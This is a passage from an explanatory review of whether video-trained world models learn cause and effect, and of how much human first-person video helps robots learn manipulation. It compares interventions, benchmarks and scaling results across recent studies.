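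Venkatesh and colleagues compare these edits to interventions on Pearl's second level, but an edit changes the predictor's input, not the mechanism that moves objects. So the predictor still estimates what usually accompanies such a movement, which is P(y | x).

An invented example shows why this matters. A cup and a spoon sit on a tray. In 8 per cent of moments in the training videos, someone moves the tray and both objects move with it. In another 2 per cent, someone lifts the cup alone:

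cup moves ← tray moves → spoon moves

- P(spoon moves | cup moves) = 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.80.
- P(spoon moves | do(cup moves)) = 0.08, because lifting the cup doesn't affect the spoon.

Moving a patch of the cup will therefore tend to move the spoon too. The user can prevent this through back-door adjustment, with the tray as the confounder, by also copying a patch of the tray to its original position. If the tray is still, the spoon should stay where it is.

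The edit then matches a real intervention, but only because the tray is visible, the videos include cups lifted from still trays, and the user knows that the tray matters. If something outside the frame moved both objects, the user would have no patch to hold still. An edit can also create a picture unlike anything in the training data. Venkatesh and colleagues, who alter a pixel to track motion, warn of this problem and address it by making the alteration extremely small.

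### Hiding an object and removing it

In *Causal-JEPA*, Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) train a model that represents each frame as a short list of objects. They hide the recent history of some objects, except for the earliest frame, and the model has to reconstruct it from the other objects. It can no longer do this by assuming that every object carries on as before. If one of two colliding balls is hidden, for example, the other ball's change of direction can help the model infer where the hidden ball was.

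One test of the method used simulated videos of colliding objects and included questions about what would have happened under different circumstances. Hiding up to four of seven object representations raised accuracy on these counterfactual questions from 48 to 69 per cent. With a different system for finding the objects, hiding two raised accuracy from 41 to 60 per cent, but hiding four lowered it to 34 per cent.

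However, hiding a ball from the model is different from removing it from the table, because the other balls still bounce off it in the video. The model can also use effects to infer causes, much as someone could infer low air pressure from a storm. Nam and colleagues don't claim to have identified true causes, and they note that the objects most useful for a prediction may be informative only because of a hidden common cause.

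Resani and Shi (*Do-JEPA*, 2026) therefore vary the action itself instead of what the model sees. They save the exact state of a simulator, run it from that state once with an action and once with a reference action, such as doing nothing, and train the model to predict the difference between the two runs. They also train a control model on the same videos, but not to predict the difference.

On a block-pushing task, comparison lowered the error in predicted effects by 28 per cent. On another pushing task with altered mass and friction, it lowered that error by about 20 per cent but raised the error in ordinary predictions by about half. Adding the comparison only after ordinary training avoided that increase and still lowered the error in predicted effects by 13 per cent.

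The gains depended on which actions the training covered. After training on one set of actions in the block-pushing task, the model predicted the block's movement no better on a differently chosen set. The method also requires a simulator that can return to exactly the same state, which real trials can't do.

Paired runs also don't reveal every causal path if the frames are too far apart. In a simulated ring of objects, the model scored 0.999 out of 1 at recovering the direct links when each step of a chain reaction had its own frame. The score dropped to 0.549 when two steps fell between frames, because A affecting B, which then affects C, looks the same as A affecting both directly.

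### Will more video be enough?

In *The Essential Role of Causality in Foundation World Models for Embodied AI*, Gupta, Gong and colleagues (2024) argue that training world models on internet video requires explicit attention to causality. They don't insist on a causal graph and accept that an ordinary predictive model can be causal if it trains on active interventions. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026), a survey, similarly recommends data built around interventions and models that represent objects separately. The causal hierarchy theorem supports this position to the extent that the video is purely observational.

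The opposing view is that video, if varied enough, will lead a model to the right mechanism. A network could memorise how each of a thousand objects falls, but a single rule would use less of its capacity. A shortcut needs more exceptions with each new kind of scene, until the true mechanism is the simplest explanation that fits the videos.

There is some evidence that video models can predict what would happen under a different action. *SPAR* (2026) cites an earlier study by Garrido and colleagues in which a model trained only to predict video became sensitive to impossible events, such as objects vanishing or changing shape. However, recognising an impossible event is easier than predicting the effect of an action. The commercial generators in *What-If World* averaged 43 per cent on pairs, well above the open generators, but the comparison doesn't show whether training on more video caused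 the difference.

Making video models larger doesn't seem to be enough to make their predictions reliable. *CRONOS* (Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski, 2026) tested generators on the same types of fall, collision and concealment while changing the viewpoint, setting or objects. The quality of the predictions varied substantially, even with changes of viewpoint, which don't affect the physics. Larger models were not necessarily more consistent, though seeing several frames instead of one did help. *CRONOS* did not test whether seeing more varied video helps. The latent-action experiments did vary the amount of video, without a clear effect on simple planning tasks.

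Varied video can help a model learn the effect of a physical property only if that property varies. Almost all video comes from Earth, so a model can fit it while treating gravity as fixed. The gravity failures in *PhysResponse* are therefore weak evidence against learning from ordinary video. Speed and friction do vary in everyday scenes, yet the lowest typical errors were still 54 per cent for speed and 69 per cent for friction. Part of the problem may be language, since few captions give a coefficient of friction. But the generators in *What-If World* also had trouble with "ice", which is an ordinary word.

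Li, Zhang and colleagues then trained one generator further on simulated videos with varied, labelled conditions. On four types of interaction absent from this training, its error in speed fell from 93 per cent to 13–16 per cent, and its error in gravity from 140 per cent to 40–69 per cent. These interactions used objects and ranges of values from the training videos. Across the full set of tests, the generator still got at most 15 per cent of paired outcomes right.

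The generator learned passively from interventional data. Its improvement therefore supports supplying such data, but not the stronger claim that researchers must build causal structure into the model.

Training could also directly reward a model for correctly predicting how outcomes differ between actions. According to *Twin Rollouts* (2026), existing rewards for video world models judge a single video on properties such as realism or whether it follows the requested action. A generator can earn these rewards without showing that a different action would have led to a different result.

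## How far does human video teach robots to manipulate objects?

Manipulation is a practical test of whether a model has learned anything about the effects of actions by watching, because a robot has to get the lid off a jar, while a generated video of someone opening one only has to look right.

A robot trained on videos of people opening jars could fail to open one for different reasons. It may lack causal knowledge, such as that turning the lid anticlockwise loosens it and pulling it doesn't. It may also have a different body from the people in the videos, with two rigid fingers instead of a hand, and it can't learn by touch from video, which doesn't record how hard anyone squeezed.

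Researchers use human video in three main ways:

- They train a network to describe what is in a video. A robot policy then receives these descriptions, called visual features, as input.
- They train a model on video, then add robot actions as an input. The result is a world model that the robot can plan with.
- They train a single policy to predict the movements of both human hands and robot arms.

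### How passive is the training?

Policies for hands and robot arms usually need video with recorded actions. *EgoDex* (2025), for example, pairs 829 hours of first-person video with the 3D positions of the wearer's hands. For larger collections, software estimates the hand positions from the images. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used such estimates for most of its 20,854 hours of first-person video. It converted 21 tracked points on each hand into the joint angles that a particular robot hand would need to match the pose. A policy can learn from these angles much as it learns from a robot's log.

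The problem with the television remote, where nobody recorded the presses, therefore mostly doesn't arise. But the estimated actions can be wrong, so *ACE-Ego-0* (2026) gives less weight to human clips with unreliable hand estimates. Without this weighting, success on a simulated tabletop benchmark fell from 72.8 to 69.2 per cent, barely above the 68.3 per cent achieved with no human video.

A model trained on tracked hand movements still learns passively. So does a model trained on most robot data, since a person usually steers the robot by remote control. The main difference is that robot data records exact actions performed by a robot's body. Both kinds of data can leave out what the person knew, such as the weight of a box they had weighed off camera.

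### Visual features

According to *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), researchers first used human video to learn features, by training networks to recognise what is in an image. The varied footage helped, but this training couldn't directly improve a robot's choice of actions.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) is a network that learned from more than a million hours of video, much of it from YouTube, by filling in missing parts. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) supplied its features to vision-language-action models, which NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* defines as robot policies that start from a network trained on images and text. Adding these features raised success by 7.4 per cent on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. On a real robot that had to put a bowl on a plate, the policy with the new features beat the original while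 using a fifth as many demonstrations.

Video isn't always the better source of features. In one comparison in *Learning from Failure* (2026), a robot succeeded 72.0 per cent of the time with features from DINOv3, a network trained on still images, and 65.3 per cent with features from a video network. A gain from better features is also weak evidence of causal knowledge, because a policy can benefit from locating a bowl precisely without being able to predict what would happen if the robot pushed it off the table.

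### World models that take robot actions

*V-JEPA 2* also describes a world model for a robot arm, V-JEPA 2-AC. Its training and use have three steps:

1. Train the network on video without actions, then freeze it.
2. Train a new predictor on just under 62 hours of a remotely controlled arm. From the features of the current frame, the gripper's position and an action, it predicts the features of the next frame.
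3. Give the model a picture of the goal. The planner tries many actions in the model and selects the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. The arm carries it out, and the planner starts again from the new frame.

The researchers tested the model on arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained on more than a million robot recordings and then further trained on the same collection of arm data.

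| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move a held cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move a held box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

The million hours of video contained no action records, so this is a better test of passive video than most. The model predicts in terms of features learned from that video, but its predictor learned what the arm's actions do entirely from the 62 hours of robot recordings. Those recordings included failed attempts, which should make the model less likely to predict that every attempt will succeed.

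When the researchers compared the model's predictions for different actions from the same frame, the action it ranked highest went in the right direction but about half the correct distance. The model was also sensitive to the camera's position, and they had to adjust the camera by hand until they found a position that worked. For picking and placing, they gave the model pictures of two intermediate goals as well as the final one.

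More video doesn't guarantee a better planner. The researchers further trained Cosmos, a video generator already trained on 20 million hours of video, on the same robot-arm data. In one laboratory, it never succeeded in picking up and placing an object, while V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts with a cup and 50 per cent with a box. Cosmos was also much slower, taking four minutes to choose each action, and its planner considered only a tenth as many candidates. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the video, because the systems differ in design as well as training data.

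*DreamDojo* (2026) introduces actions earlier in training. Its world model trains first on 44,000 hours of first-person human video, with latent actions in place of the missing action records, and then on a small amount of data from the target robot. The paper reports that the model can handle unfamiliar objects and surroundings. In principle, such a model could learn what actions do before it has any robot data. However, as described earlier, a latent action can mix what someone did with the result.

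### One policy for hands and robot arms

Kareer and colleagues started with a policy already trained on a large and varied collection of robot data, then collected 14 hours of human video for four tasks. The people wore head cameras, repeated each task many times and kept their hands in view, so the video was closer to a set of demonstrations than to footage of everyday life. In the final training, half the data came from these recordings and half from robots doing the most similar task available.

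Each test included something that only the human video had shown:

| Task | Shown only in human video | Without human video | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a dresser | The home | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Put eggs in cartons | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows give success rates, and the others are based on how many objects ended up in the right place. In the egg task, the robot could already pick up an egg and put it in a carton, but it chose the carton at random. Videos of people showed which carton to use. Since an egg behaves the same way in either carton, the robot learned the goal of the task from these videos, not a new effect of its actions.

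The benefit of human video depended on how much robot training the policy already had and how varied it was. Policies with no earlier robot training, or with a quarter of the usual variety, gained nothing from the human video. For the dresser, even half the variety produced no gain. Kareer and colleagues also found that the policy's internal representations of human and robot recordings formed separate groups after little earlier training but overlapped after more varied training.

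Zheng and colleagues put the human video first:

1. Train a policy on the 20,854 hours of tracked human hands.
2. Train it on 50 hours of people and 4 hours of a robot doing similar tabletop tasks, with cameras in matching positions.
3. Train it on robot demonstrations of the task itself, usually 100.

The tasks required skilful fingers, such as separating one card from a deck, picking up fruit with tongs and transferring liquid with a syringe. The full procedure improved average success by 54 per cent over a policy with no pretraining. In another test, the policy was given one robot demonstration and 100 human demonstrations of each new task. It folded shirts with 88 per cent success and unscrewed bottles with 55 per cent. Policies failed when either of the first two training stages was left out.

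### Where are the gains large?

Human video helps most when a task needs something that the robot data lacks. *FloMo* (2026) tested a robot on closing a cabinet, pulling a string and putting a highlighter in a bowl. The researchers searched the text descriptions of their robot data and found no mention of cabinets, strings or markers. Their human video showed people closing a cabinet door, pulling string from a spool and putting a pen in a bowl.

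The robot succeeded in 60 per cent of trials with the human video and in 7 per cent (one trial in 15) without it. That video totalled only about 82 hours, so the relevance of footage can matter more than its quantity.

Gains are smaller on simulated benchmarks where the robot data is already good preparation. In *ACE-Ego-0*, human video added 4.5 percentage points. *UniWAM* (2026) reports a similar gain for a world action model. Training on robot data and questions about images gave 67.1 per cent success, and adding human video raised this to 71.7 per cent. Robot data raised success much more, from 46.2 to 67.5 per cent.

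Human video can even make a policy slightly worse. *AffordanceWAM* (2026) tested human video with and without affordance labels, which mark where and how someone can act on an object. The table shows success on simulated kitchen tasks.

| | Robot data only | Robot data and human video |
|---|---|---|
| No affordance labels | 57.3% | 55.1% |
| Affordance labels | 63.7% | 69.4% |

A human hand and a robot gripper look different, but both may need to take hold of a drawer by its handle. Labelling the handle in both kinds of footage gives the model a common feature to learn. Without the labels, the model has to learn which of the many changes in a human video matter for control. The human video had no action records, so the reversal also suggests that such footage needs some other guidance to be useful.

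### Is the remaining gap causal or physical?

Most of these comparisons only show that human video helped. To find out which gap it closed, researchers have to change one part of the training at a time.

*DUO Policy* (2026) most directly measures how much the difference in appearance matters. It normally draws the robot's gripper into the human footage. Without this step, the recorded movements were the same, but the success rate fell by 31.7 percentage points. Removing training on the human footage altogether lowered it by 67.3 points, because 40 robot demonstrations couldn't cover all the positions in which the robot had to work.

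The system uses two policies, one trained on human video and one on the robot, and a third component decides which is in control. While making coffee, the human-trained policy moved the arm through free space, and the robot-trained policy grasped the mug, inserted the coffee pod and pressed the button. The robot changes something in those last three steps, so the human video mainly helped get the arm to the right place. When the researchers used a single policy for everything, success fell by 13 to 15 points.

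Other comparisons also find that robots have difficulty at the point of contact. Zheng and colleagues trained on the same human videos but kept only the wrist movement. The resulting policies often held tools too weakly or closed the hand too soon. Adding finger positions helped, but two hands in the same position can still press with different force. Kareer and colleagues didn't estimate when a human hand was opening or closing, so their policy learned to use its gripper from robot data alone. *Ego2Contact* (2026) addresses this gap by predicting touch from first-person human video.

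Differences between what human and robot cameras see matter for some tasks. Many robots have cameras on their wrists, so Kareer and colleagues put small cameras on people's wrists too. This footage improved results on the dresser and table tasks, but not on the spice or egg tasks.

They also compared human video with 7.45 hours of data from a different model of robot arm. On the table-clearing task, both improved on the baseline, but neither was as good as data from the target robot. The other arm's data included its actions, so missing action records can't explain its shortfall. The difference in bodies is a more likely explanation, and it may also account for much of the shortfall with human video.

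In *FloMo*, by contrast, the robot trained without human video could often make contact but didn't complete the movement. It got hold of the string in four trials out of five but pulled it successfully only once. So the video taught the robot something other than how to grip. The robot may have learned that pulling draws the string out, or only that pulling usually follows grasping. A test could have the model predict what would happen if someone pushed a cabinet door near its hinge, which people seldom do. A model that had learned only the usual movement would have no basis for predicting that the door would hardly move.

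Human video may also help a robot learn to try again after a mistake. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) describes two policies that didn't attempt a second grasp when the first failed, because no demonstration in their training data had shown one. A policy that had trained on human videos, where people do try again, could recover. The researchers argue that it needed to learn when to try again, not any new physics. The policies also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the human videos enabled the recovery.

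*Cross-Embodiment Causal Transfer from Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a useful control that shuffles the frames within each human clip but keeps the same images, labels and amount of training. The robot recordings stay in the correct order. If shuffling made no difference, the benefit of the human video would have to come from what things look like. If shuffling removed the benefit, the order of events would matter, as it must for any knowledge of cause and effect. Even then, the model might have learned only which movement usually comes next.

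### How the gains grow with more video

The largest experiment so far tested Dyna-2, a world action model from Dyna Robotics. gmagazine reports that the company trained versions on 1,000 to a million hours of first-person human video, then gave each version at most 10 hours of robot data per task, for 14 tasks.

| Hours of human video | Average score on 14 tasks | Turning a key in a lockbox | Unscrewing a bottle cap |
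|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 28% | 0% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 45% | 0% | 40% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% | 90% | 50% |

Dyna Robotics (2026) announced that performance improves smoothly with every added hour and hasn't reached a plateau. The average keeps rising, but individual tasks improve less smoothly. If all 14 tasks count equally, the lockbox alone accounts for about 6 of the last 8 points gained, and the other tasks gained less than 2 points on average from 900,000 more hours.

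According to topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, the training footage came with tracked hand positions and estimated actions, although Dyna Robotics describes the training as using video alone. The same account notes that the company ran and scored its own tests, though 27 of the 39 tasks in a separate test of action prediction came from a public data set.

That separate test gives better evidence about video without actions. The researchers kept 50,000 hours of video with action labels and added up to 50,000 hours without them. They measured how well the model predicted the actions in robot recordings, although it had never trained on a robot.

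| Hours of video added without action labels | Error in predicting robot actions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.340 |
| 1,000 | 0.245 |
| 10,000 | 0.170 |
| 50,000 | 0.120 |

The first 1,000 hours produced more than 40% of the total improvement. Adding 750,000 unlabelled hours to 250,000 labelled ones lowered the error only from 0.10 to 0.084. The unlabelled video didn't improve predictions of human actions, so it seems to have helped the model transfer what it had learned to a different body. These results measure error in predicting recorded actions, not how often a robot succeeds when it acts.

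Zheng and colleagues found that robots' average task score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000, on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy's error in predicting human hand movements fell by about the same amount each time the video doubled, and correlated closely with the robots' performance. *Motus2* (2026) found the same pattern in prediction error between 2,000 and 20,000 hours of stereo video, but that measurement didn't involve a robot.

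In one study, *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026) varied the amount of human video used to learn how scenes change while keeping the robot data fixed. topicqueue reports that the system's score on a real robot was still rising when the human video reached 53,000 hours. In Garrido and colleagues' simple planning tests, by contrast, more video made no clear difference.

Human video can also be more useful than the same amount of robot data in the first stage of training. *HumanScale* found this by comparing errors in predicted actions with up to 5,000 hours of each, especially when the test differed from the later robot training. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) compared success on simulated tasks, and human video led to more success in all three test settings with 500, 1,000 and 5,000 hours.

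*Learning from Failure* made a related comparison, but its robot practises the task itself after the initial training, so it is not a purely passive learner. The robot succeeded 85.3 per cent of the time after training on human video, 61.3 per cent after training on a robot data set of the same size, and 52.0 per cent without human video. With half the human video, it succeeded 60.0 per cent of the time, so most of the benefit came from the second half.

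The likely reason is that an hour of people's everyday activities usually shows more objects and places than an hour of robot data from a laboratory. The advantage can disappear when both kinds of data show the same task. Kareer and colleagues found human and robot data about equally useful for sorting eggs and tidying the dresser. But for clearing the table, human data alone gave a score of 25 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for data from the target robot.

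### How much robot data is still needed?

All the systems in the table below used robot data before their tests on real robots.

| System or study | Human video | Robot data |
|---|---|---|
| *V-JEPA 2* | Over 1,000,000 hours | Under 62 hours |
| Dyna Robotics | Over 1,000,000 hours | Up to 10 hours per task |
| *JoyAI-RA 0.5* | Over 53,000 hours | Over 8,000 hours |
| Zheng and colleagues | About 20,900 hours | 4 hours, plus 20 or 100 demonstrations per task |
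| Kareer and colleagues | 14 hours | A large general collection, plus data on similar tasks |

The *V-JEPA 2* figure includes general online video as well as footage of people handling objects. The model's robot data didn't come from the laboratories where it was tested, whereas most of the other systems trained on the tested task or a similar one.

A small amount of robot data can help a lot if the human video is relevant. Dyna-2 reached its 50 per cent score for unscrewing bottle caps with about 10 minutes of robot demonstrations. But without robot data, results are still poor. *Multi-View Latent Action Pretraining for Cross-Embodiment Robot Learning from Videos* (2026) reports success of about 20 per cent in that case and describes this as too low for practical use.

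The same paper measured what a few demonstrations add:

| | No demonstrations on the target robot | Five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Without video | 6% | 23% |
| With video | 26% | 42% |

Video therefore helped slightly more than five robot demonstrations did, and the gain from combining them was almost exactly the sum of their separate gains. Human data still improved success when the robot had 50 demonstrations of a task.
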